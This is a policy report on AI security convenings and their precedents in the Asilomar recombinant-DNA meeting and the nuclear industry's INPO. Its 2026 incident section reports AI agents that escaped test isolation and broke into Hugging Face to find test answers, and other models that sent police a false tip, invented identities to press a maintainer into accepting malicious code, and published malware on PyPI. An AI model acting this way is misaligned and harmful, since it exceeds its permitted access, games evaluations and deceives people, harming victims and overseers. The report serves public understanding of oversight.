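# Convening AI developers, investors, governments and infrastructure providers on AI security: precedents for summits and emergency standards

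## What a security convening is and why AI has prompted several

A security convening is a meeting at which parties who do not answer to one another try to agree on joint action against a common danger. Scientists, companies and governments have called such meetings over genetic engineering, nuclear power, flaws in internet software and attacks on pipelines. Since 2023 they have also called them over artificial intelligence (AI). Several more followed in 2026, the year AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

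On 2 December 2026 three US security agencies announced that the administration was bringing together AI developers, cloud companies, chip designers and manufacturers, and the operators of critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water, banking and hospitals whose failure would endanger the public. The agencies set no timetable and no technical requirements, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's term for advanced AI since September 2026. It does not imply that AI exceeds humans in everything.)

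### Forms of convening

A one-off summit brings ministers or chief executives together for a day or two, usually in public, and ends in a declaration or a set of pledges. The international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 are examples. Governments can arrange a summit quickly and it attracts attention, but afterwards nobody is responsible for checking the pledges unless the summit assigned that job.

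A closed technical working group is smaller, and its members can change a system themselves, such as the engineers who maintain a piece of software. They meet in confidence because they often work on coordinated disclosure, which means keeping a security flaw secret until the people who can fix it have a fix ready. Most such groups form by invitation among people who already trust one another, but a government can also order the creation of one. In July 2026 the White House set up a coordination group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information on software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find, to avoid duplicating each other's work. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, said that the group included developers of open-source models but did not specify which developers were involved, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity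 Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

Some convenings produce a standing industry body. Nvidia, Microsoft, Cloudflare and other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance in 2026 to build and share open security tools. StartupCafe's *Databricks, Nvidia, Microsoft și alte companii IT formează o nouă alianță* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not members. An industry body can discipline only its members, so their absence limits what the alliance could require of the companies that train the most capable models.

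A formal standards body follows a written procedure in which it publishes a draft, collects comments and then approves a text. This is slow, but it produces a document that contracts and laws can cite. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does much of this work. Its standards include the encryption standards that the government, in its December 2026 cryptography warning, urged companies to adopt.

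### Kinds of standard

A standard is a stated rule or technical requirement that others can use to check a product or a company's conduct. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law enforces, and it may be too vague to check in this way. The difference can be small. On 3 December 2026 the White House met six AI and technology companies and announced that signatories of its AI accord would have "minimum internal standards" for controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can check whether the companies met that date, but it is harder for them to judge whether the standards are any good while they remain internal.

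Anybody can adopt a voluntary standard, including a single company or an agency that can't compel compliance. Adoption may take weeks, or years if a formal body seeks consensus. A company that ignores the standard breaks no law, but it may lose customers, or its insurance if the insurer requires compliance. In the US, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies defined a control incident as a significant action by such an agent that neither its operator nor an adversary directed and that breaches limits on its task or on human oversight. They recommended that companies notify affected parties, preserve evidence and check containment before resuming work, but created no legal duty to do so, as Eurasia Review's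 *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains.

Mandatory standards come from a legislature or a regulator it has authorised to set them. The regulator normally has to publish a draft, hear objections and revise it, which often takes more than a year. Companies that ignore the final rule risk a fine, a court order or the loss of a licence.

An emergency standard is a rule that an authority adopts faster than its normal procedure allows, sometimes within days, and usually for a limited time until a permanent rule replaces it. While in force, it can carry the same penalties as any other mandatory rule. An existing law must allow the authority to skip the usual steps. Without such a law, a government has to pass one or ask for voluntary action, even when the danger is urgent. A profession can also set provisional rules for itself, but these depend on the voluntary cooperation of its members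 and their funders.

### The Hugging Face incident and later disclosures

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had isolated the test environment and, to measure the models' maximum ability, reduced the refusals that normally stop them from helping with hacking. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. The models reached the internet and then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers, to look for the test answers. No human operator had ordered the attack. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the attack involved roughly 700 agents and took place from 8 to 13 July.

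Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out, reported the matter to the police and went public on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI had meanwhile found the odd activity on its own side. It learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials concerned and heard that Hugging Face had already done so, according to the software developer Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which cites an OpenAI conference talk. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. Its technical report of 26 August traced their behaviour back more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks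 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs on which the company failed to act. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the earlier weeks.

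Other developers then checked their own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed one such case on 5 August, and Google confirmed three from May on 18 September, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives these dates. The models reached all seven outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular. Tom's Guide notes that the three developers blamed misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had worked around restrictions. In October Anthropic added two cases of another kind. One of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another had invented identities to press a software maintainer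 into accepting malicious code.

Wider counts vary because people count different things. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised action from the four developers between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Including other documented cases, he counts more than 80. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to Tom's Guide. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes. Some of those episodes may turn out to be trivial.

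The same event can also appear in two counts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that agents had taken unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, without causing harm. One of those actions appears to be the incident Anthropic described in October, in which an agent pressured a software maintainer. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so Eurasia Review rightly warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial products. None of these totals is final, because many disclosures come weeks or months after the event, as CNA reported.

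### Who controls what

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, decide what to train, when to release it and who gets access. In an incident, only the developer can take one of its closed models out of use everywhere. OpenAI did this with its research prototype by deactivating it, encrypting it and closing it to its own researchers. A developer loses this control once it publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Hugging Face benefited from this availability in July, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its engineers instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. An attacker could also run the model this way, and its developer could not stop them.

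Infrastructure providers control the computing power, accounts, networks and code hosting that AI systems depend on. One of Anthropic's agents published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. PyPI removed it, and only the host can remove a package without its publisher's consent. Revoking credentials also depends on who controls them. According to TechRadar, the October practices call for a developer to revoke the credentials under its own control, which leaves every affected company to revoke its own.

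Investors and insurers control money and the conditions attached to it. An investor can hold back the next round of funding until a developer accepts an outside audit, and an insurer can cancel or refuse cover. Either step could change how a developer runs its next test, though it would not have stopped the July attack, which moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The appeals of 2026 gave investors and insurers little to do. The open letter on cyber defence that more than 100 organisations signed in August set tasks for technology providers, governments and frontier developers, but The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* mentions none for investors or insurers. The December statement by the US agencies lists financial services among the critical sectors to protect.

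Governments make law, gather intelligence and buy enough technology to set security terms in their contracts. They can also learn things about a model that its competitors and customers cannot. An executive order of June 2026 provided for NSA-led classified testing of frontier models, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. During an incident, only a government can legally forbid a company to supply a model. The US State Department used this kind of power in June, before the summer's disclosures, when it decided on export controls for Anthropic's most advanced model, according to The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*.

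This division of control is the best argument for holding convenings. In July Hugging Face could revoke credentials but did not know where the attack came from. OpenAI could switch off the model but did not know that its own agents were the intruders Hugging Face had reported. AI companies had models that could have sped up the investigation, but their safeguards blocked Hugging Face from using them. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access. The developers' use of a shared contractor, Irregular, also supports convening. Irregular said that Meta's case involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, so the developers had separately met what was partly the same problem.

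Industry critics argue more simply that the companies were careless with their own security. If the critics are right, each company can fix much of the problem itself, without a meeting. The two explanations are partly compatible. Better isolation at OpenAI would probably have prevented the attack, but Hugging Face still would not have known whom to call in an emergency.

The series began before Hugging Face disclosed the incident. On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. The White House announced its coordination group shortly before the disclosure. Officials then feared that criminals and hostile states would use AI to find flaws. A second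 danger emerged over the summer, when AI agents carried out attacks without an attacker directing them. The two dangers call for partly different participants, because a bank can repair a flaw that a criminal might exploit but cannot inspect a developer's test environment.

### Seven questions for comparing the cases

This report uses eight precedents, five from other technologies and three from AI, to assess what such meetings can achieve. It compares them on seven points: what triggered the convening, who called it, who took part, who paid, how long it took to get a rule, whether the rule was binding, and what measured results followed. The time to a rule runs from the trigger to the first text that participants had to follow or had promised to follow. A measured result is a change that somebody counted outside the meeting, such as machines repaired or accidents avoided, so the number of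 signatures on a declaration does not qualify.

The coordination group of July 2026 shows how uneven the answers can be. Fear that attackers would use AI against banks, hospitals and energy networks prompted President Trump to convene it through a June order to the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Defense Department and the NSA. The participants were AI developers and providers of essential services, most of them unnamed. The group formed quickly, within weeks of the order, but so far it is an arrangement for sharing information rather than a rule. Claims Journal reported no budget, no penalty for companies that stay away and no count of flaws repaired.

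## Asilomar, 1975: scientists set provisional rules for genetic engineering

The oldest of the eight precedents is a meeting of about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. They met to decide how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Scientists had paused some of these experiments the year before, for fear of creating new diseases. The day after the meeting ended, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, adopted the meeting's conclusions as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

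### From warning to rule

The controversy began with an experiment planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught Mertz on a summer course, telephoned Berg on 28 June 1971 to object, and Berg later postponed the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of what followed, but Fredrickson was not a neutral witness, because he directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and oversaw its guidelines.

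In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal scientific meetings in New England, that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The method was simple and worked on DNA from different sources. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, sent the request in a letter on 17 July, and *Science* printed it in September.

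The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which reported on 18 July 1974. Its members asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One type would give a strain of bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked the NIH to set up an advisory body to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, no discipline had voluntarily adopted a moratorium in a new field before.

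Scientists took a year from the Gordon Conference letter to make their first promise (the moratorium), 19 months to get interim rules and three years to get the full guidelines, which the NIH published in July 1976. If Pollack's telephone call counts as the warning, the interim rules took three years and eight months. The NIH committee first met on 28 February 1975 and adopted the conference's provisional statement the same day. It could do so because Berg's group had asked for such a committee seven months earlier, so a body with the power to use the statement already existed.

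### Matching containment to risk

The scientists at Asilomar disagreed about how dangerous the work was, and they had little means of finding out, since the experiments that could have settled the question were often the ones suspected of being dangerous. They could still agree on a procedure. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives its two principles: researchers should treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The estimates would be intuitive at first and would improve with knowledge, as *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* explains. A scientist who thought the danger imaginary could therefore accept strict rules in the hope that they would later be loosened.

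Physical containment uses equipment, working practices and the building itself to keep an organism inside the laboratory. The conference set four levels of it, from minimal to high, which *CRISPR as agent* considers the meeting's most significant outcome. Biological containment uses a bacterium, plasmid or virus so weakened that it would die if it escaped. This offered a way to restart research that physical barriers alone would have confined to a few laboratories. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, led a session on the idea on the second afternoon, and that night some participants sketched a safer version of lambda, a virus that infects bacteria.

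*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reconstructs the race to produce human insulin in bacteria, which shows how the scheme worked in practice. Scientists suspected that animal DNA carried hidden viruses, including some that cause cancer, and considered mammalian DNA especially likely to contain something harmful to humans. Putting the natural human insulin gene into bacteria therefore required a P4 laboratory, the strictest level of physical containment. The plasmid carrying the gene also needed NIH certification. In January 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), began cloning the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that he wrongly believed the NIH had cleared. His colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them.

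Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech in 1976, did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so he hired two chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch. The guidelines addressed the danger of unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA. A synthetic gene contains none, so the experiment fell outside the guidelines. By September 1978 the team had the artificial gene working in bacteria. Although Boyer chose this method to avoid the rules, it was a good result for a regulator, because the rules had pushed a company towards a method without the suspected hazard.

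### Who came and what they left out

Berg drew up the final invitation list himself, inviting about 90 Americans and about 60 people from 12 other countries, including the Soviet Union. Some of the scientists worked for companies such as Merck, General Electric and Searle, but nobody formally represented an organisation. Four lawyers spoke. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Public money paid for the meeting. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* credits an NIH contract and a National Science Foundation grant.

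The most awkward gap was in expertise. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel how many of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience. He later described the participants as "a bunch of innocents abroad". Critics of the technology were missing too. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who proposed to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not invite him. Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, sent an open letter asking for public participation and a longer moratorium, but the conference never formally discussed it.

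David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. Biologists then thought a recent treaty banning biological weapons had largely dealt with the threat. But the Soviet Union had just begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it, according to the historian Cobb (2025) in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*.

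Commercial interests stayed in the background as well. Stanford had applied in November 1974 for a patent on the method that Cohen and Boyer had developed. Berg learned of it before the meeting and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussion. When a former collaborator asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it. Cobb thinks that disclosure would have made the whole exercise look like a way of getting rich quickly, which seems right. The participants were judging rules for a technique without knowing that two of the people in the room might profit from it. (Cohen had written beforehand that he would receive no personal gain from the patent.)

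### Enforcement through research money

Congress passed no law to put the Asilomar rules into effect. The NIH paid for much of the research and could make its guidelines a condition of funding, so it acted as the regulator. Universities also had to have a local committee, with at least one outside member, review the experiments. The French government had already used research funding this way in the summer of 1974, when its research agency imposed a pause like the American one through its grant reviews.

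This arrangement suited a field in which nearly everyone depended on grants. But a funder, like an investor in an AI company, has no power over those who do not need its money, and private companies were outside the guidelines from the start. Stanford offered a partial remedy in 1976, when Cohen said the university would require companies licensing its patent to follow the NIH rules. Yi finds little evidence in the insulin race that this requirement controlled anyone.

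Even where the NIH had authority through its funding, compliance depended heavily on the laboratories themselves. The UCSF breach came out because rumours spread, a reporter telephoned and the university investigated. A researcher who observed Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By then scientists had better evidence on two of the main fears. A conference at Falmouth in 1977 concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut infection. Biologists had also discovered introns, stretches that interrupt the genes of animals and plants. Bacteria lack the machinery to remove them, so a natural animal gene was unlikely to produce a working protein in a bacterium. The NIH revised the rules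 as knowledge grew, as their designers had expected. But there was also commercial pressure to relax them, because Genentech's success had shown how much the technique might be worth. It is hard to say how much of the relaxation was due to the evidence and how much to the commercial pressure.

### Restraint or self-interest?

Admirers present Asilomar as a profession restraining itself before anyone forced it to, and there is much truth in this. Mertz could have been the first person to clone a gene, but she gave up the attempt. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, stopped experiments already under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum about the hazards. Scientists compete to be first, so these were sacrifices. But the restraint did not burden everyone equally. Yi points out that the halt to work on tumour viruses gave an opportunity to Cohen and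 Boyer, who used other materials.

Historians have made two main criticisms. One is that the agenda was too narrow. GMWatch (2025), a group critical of genetic engineering, quotes Charles Weiner as writing that the meeting dwelt "on the means, not the ends". Robert Sinsheimer, who took part, complained within the year that nobody had explicitly considered the broader social or ethical implications, according to Inf'OGM (2025). Baltimore had argued in his opening remarks that questions of values and politics could obscure the technical discussion of hazards. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky thought the organisers should have consulted environmental and occupational health groups, but conceded that they might have lost control of the issues if the process had been more open.

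Baltimore had good reason to keep the agenda narrow, because a debate about eugenics would probably have left the meeting without any rules. The participants barely managed to agree on containment in three and a half days. The organisers wrote the statement overnight, and at the final show of hands four or five people opposed it, among them James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Cohen objected that he could not support something without seeing its wording, and Anderson voted in favour only because he had not had time to consider all the issues. But protesters, town meetings and legislators later took up the questions the meeting had excluded, and Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations before the dispute calmed.

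The other criticism is that the scientists wanted to keep legislators away. In Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, the historian Susan Wright describes Asilomar as "an inherently political event", meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. Cobb likewise thinks participants accepted reform because they feared harsher federal regulation. Fredrickson's sympathetic account supports them. On the last evening, a law professor described the liability researchers might face and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up controlling their work. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then resolved to close ranks and show they could finish the job themselves. Cohen later campaigned against legislation, and Wright's *Molecular Politics* has a chapter on how the bills of 1977 and 1978 failed.

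Fredrickson defends the scientists by arguing that they put at risk the freedom their work depended on, and that critics should judge them by what they knew in 1975. The two accounts of their motives can both be true, because fear of legislation gave scientists a reason to write rules that outsiders would take seriously, and the rules did delay experiments that many of them wanted to do. In *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, McElheny (2015), a journalist who covered the meeting for *The New York Times*, worries less about narrow agendas than about irrational fears taking over a debate like Asilomar's.

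Asilomar produced binding rules, but whether they prevented any harm is unknown. None of the feared epidemics had occurred by 1991, but Fredrickson himself says this can't be used to judge the conference. He is right, because the hazards may never have existed.

### The fiftieth-anniversary meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries, including social scientists, artists, activists and Indigenous representatives, met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. Their discussions covered biological weapons, which the organisers of the 1975 meeting had excluded. They did not reach a common verdict on the 1975 model. Instead of issuing one statement, as in 1975, they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10 per cent of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant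 DNA guidelines*.

The looser format let people who disagreed publish side by side, but it gave regulators less to work with. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) distinguishes the promises made in 1975 from the requests made in 2025. In 1975 scientists promised to restrict their own work, and the NIH could turn that promise into a rule. The 2025 entreaties ask other people to act, so their signatories have promised nothing that an agency could enforce. Despite the broader participation, campaigners and academics disputed the meeting's democratic standing in an open statement, reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), and argued that scientists must not regulate themselves.

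Cobb, who attended, concluded that a technology should be debated before it is commercialized, because large financial interests make it much harder to restrict. He cited AI as a debate that came too late.

One appeal proposed applying the containment levels of 1975 to AI models used in biology, with stricter limits on access for riskier models, but said that such tiers would not be enough by themselves. Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, shows why. Its developers had left out the sequences of known human viruses, but within a month of publication, a user had added them back and posted the altered model online.

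## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: an industry body backed by insurers

At Asilomar, scientists wrote the rules and a government funder enforced them. Four years later, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the worst in the history of US commercial nuclear power, American electricity companies set up and paid for their own institute to inspect one another's plants. They gradually tied its findings to their insurance.

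The accident began on 28 March 1979 at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. As a result, about half the core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to a background paper by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors.

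### Founding the institute

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Kemeny Commission Report from the pages of Nuclear News*, President Carter announced a twelve-member commission in April 1979 under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October the commission blamed the accident more on human and organisational failings than on equipment. It wanted the industry to set and monitor its own safety standards for management, quality assurance and operating procedures. It also asked Carter to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but he kept the five-member structure.

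One failing was that utilities learned little from each other's mishaps. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The utilities incorporated the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the Kemeny Commission published its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. INPO's chairman, William Lee of Duke Power, dated the idea to April and May 1979. The World Association of Nuclear Operators' page *Our history* presents INPO as a response to the commission and dates its formal establishment to December 1979. At a meeting with the NRC in March 1980, Lee said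 the utilities had wrongly "equated safety with compliance with regulation". The transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), is a good guide to what the founders intended.

INPO's budget for 1980 was $11 million. Each utility paid according to a points system, with one point for joining, one for each site and half a point for each reactor, regardless of the reactor's size unless it was very small. At about $39,000 a point, a utility with two reactors on one site owed roughly $117,000. By March, 54 of the 64 eligible companies had paid and none had refused.

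The first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine and helped set up the navy's reactor inspection teams. He borrowed 11 of his first 36 staff from the utilities, all experienced operators. An advisory council included two former members of the Kemeny Commission, a specialist in aviation safety and a Texan who sat on the boards of environmental organisations. The council brought in a wider range of people than Asilomar had, but it could only advise, and utility executives controlled the board.

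### Why utilities feared one another's accidents

In 1979 most utilities held a local monopoly, so a company in North Carolina lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania run its reactors better, but it could lose a great deal if that company had an accident. Another meltdown anywhere might have turned the public, regulators and lenders against every reactor in the country, so careful utilities had a selfish reason to inspect careless ones. This dependence is the theme of *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first in-depth study of how American nuclear safety changed after 1979.

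The blogger Devanney gives more weight to financial liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, every reactor owner must help to compensate the public if an accident at any plant causes damage beyond that plant's own liability cover. In his view, Three Mile Island made the owners realise that they were insuring one another, and they founded INPO in response. The two explanations are compatible, since in both of them each company has a stake in how the others behave.

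The utilities also wanted to influence the regulator. At the March 1980 meeting, Lee asked the NRC to set priorities among its new demands and mentioned an estimate that one action plan under discussion would take 13,000 person-years. Commissioner Peter Bradford warned that self-regulating groups sometimes protect "the lowest common denominator".

### From inspection to insurance

Under INPO's original plan for evaluations, a team of six to eight people would spend one to two weeks at a plant. They would watch how the staff operated and maintained it, check training, radiation protection and emergency plans, and examine how senior managers ran the company's nuclear business. The team would compare all this with the best practice at any plant in the country, whereas the NRC's inspectors checked whether a plant met the legal minimum. Each team was to include an engineer on loan from another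 utility, who would take good ideas back to their own company. INPO later reviewed every plant about every two years, and by 2010 some 13,000 experts had taken part, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

INPO also studied mishaps between inspections. Under the 1980 plan, INPO and the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, another industry body, each had to sign off on every event report that a utility filed with the NRC. If a report held a lesson, the other utilities had to say what they had done about it, and the next inspection team would check. Such a system might have passed the 1977 warning from Davis-Besse on to Three Mile Island. After an incident at the Crystal River plant in Florida on 26 February 1980, INPO staff arrived the next day and had a draft report within two weeks.

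The visit ends with a confidential report and a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. The utility's chief executive receives the findings in person. INPO's president has also read out the grades, company by company, at a closed meeting of the industry's chief executives. A bad grade there embarrasses an executive in front of peers whose businesses his plant endangers. This sanction costs almost nothing to impose, and it falls on someone who can replace managers and approve spending.

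The insurer adds a financial sanction. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, owned by the utilities it insures. They planned for it to pay for replacement electricity starting six months after an accident, at about $2 million a week for the first year and $1 million a week for the second. Members pay a premium and can owe more if another member has a large loss. One utility executive told the NRC that he therefore wanted to be sure "my colleagues are just as good as I am". The founders had hoped to make INPO membership a condition of insurance from the start, but their lawyers feared this would break antitrust law.

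The link between INPO membership and insurance later became part of the insurance contract. *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015), a filing to the NRC, includes the 2014 property policy of the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors. The annual premium was $4.785 million, and NEIL could demand up to ten times that amount in addition to cover losses, including other members' losses. If INPO suspends or cancels the plant's membership and nobody tells NEIL within five business days, the policy ends automatically. If NEIL is told in time, the policy continues, but NEIL's board can cancel it with sixty days' notice. A plant's INPO grade also affects the cost of its insurance, according to World Nuclear News.

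These clauses have force because, since Three Mile Island, the NRC has required property insurance at every reactor site, now at least $1.06 billion, and only NEIL offers it. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that the credit-rating agency AM Best also says NEIL underwrites essentially all the property cover of US nuclear utilities. A plant that INPO expelled would risk losing its insurance and therefore its right to operate. Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. The South Texas policy is less strict than Devanney suggests, but it still makes expulsion serious, even though INPO membership is formally voluntary.

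### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how long an executive could resist his peers. INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant's management to the company's leaders, with little effect. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that its approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and that its recovery plan was inadequate. The chairman and the president left soon afterwards, and the first reactor restarted in 1989 under new management.

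INPO had diagnosed the problem before the NRC acted, but the company did not change its leadership until its plant was idle and it needed the regulator's consent to restart. Peer pressure worked elsewhere without a shutdown order. INPO's president told a federal commission in 2010 that in its first 15 years the institute had persuaded some companies to close plants or delay their start-up until they had resolved specific safety problems. Peach Bottom suggests that the worst-run companies may be the least likely to listen.

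The failure at Davis-Besse was different. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick held in the pressure at that spot. Rust-coloured deposits had been visible on the lid two years earlier, but INPO's inspections had not led the owner, FirstEnergy, to investigate them properly. In late 2001 NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The plant then stayed shut for two years.

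Many engineers had assumed that boric acid would dry into harmless crystals on the hot lid. Inspectors from the same industry are likely to share such assumptions, even if they are willing to criticise a colleague's plant. The regulator also missed the damage, so having a second inspector with the same information was not enough in this case.

### How much credit INPO deserves

The industry's figures show large improvements. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of the electricity it could have generated at full power all year, a ratio called the capacity factor. By 2010 the figure was about 91 per cent. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. World Nuclear News took these numbers from the testimony of James Ellis, then INPO's president, who had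 an interest in presenting them well.

The fall in shutdowns is the most useful of these measures for judging safety. A reactor shuts down automatically when something has gone wrong, and each shutdown tests equipment and staff. Capacity factors reflect business performance more than safety, since a plant that postpones an inspection, as Davis-Besse did, generates more electricity in the meantime.

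INPO was only one of several changes after the accident. The NRC also imposed new requirements for training, control rooms and emergency planning, and placed inspectors permanently at the plants. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. An economics paper, *Uranium Triangle* (2022), suggests that plants became safer as the industry lost the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had enjoyed since 1954. If these accounts are right, outside pressure deserves some of the credit that INPO claims.

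Economic deregulation came later, from the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition and utilities sold reactors to companies that earned money only when the reactors ran. Those owners had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, even without pressure from the institute. Capacity factors rose most steeply in the 1990s, when Congress was pressing the NRC to ease off, so stricter regulation cannot fully explain the rise. Better management before and after the sales could explain it.

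A 1998 MIT study offers some support for INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the study modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The study appeared before most of the reactor sales, so the new owners cannot account for its result. Tighter regulation is harder to rule out, because every utility both joined INPO and faced the NRC, which left no group of plants for comparison. INPO probably helped most in reducing shutdowns, since its inspectors concentrated on the operating and maintenance practices that often cause them.

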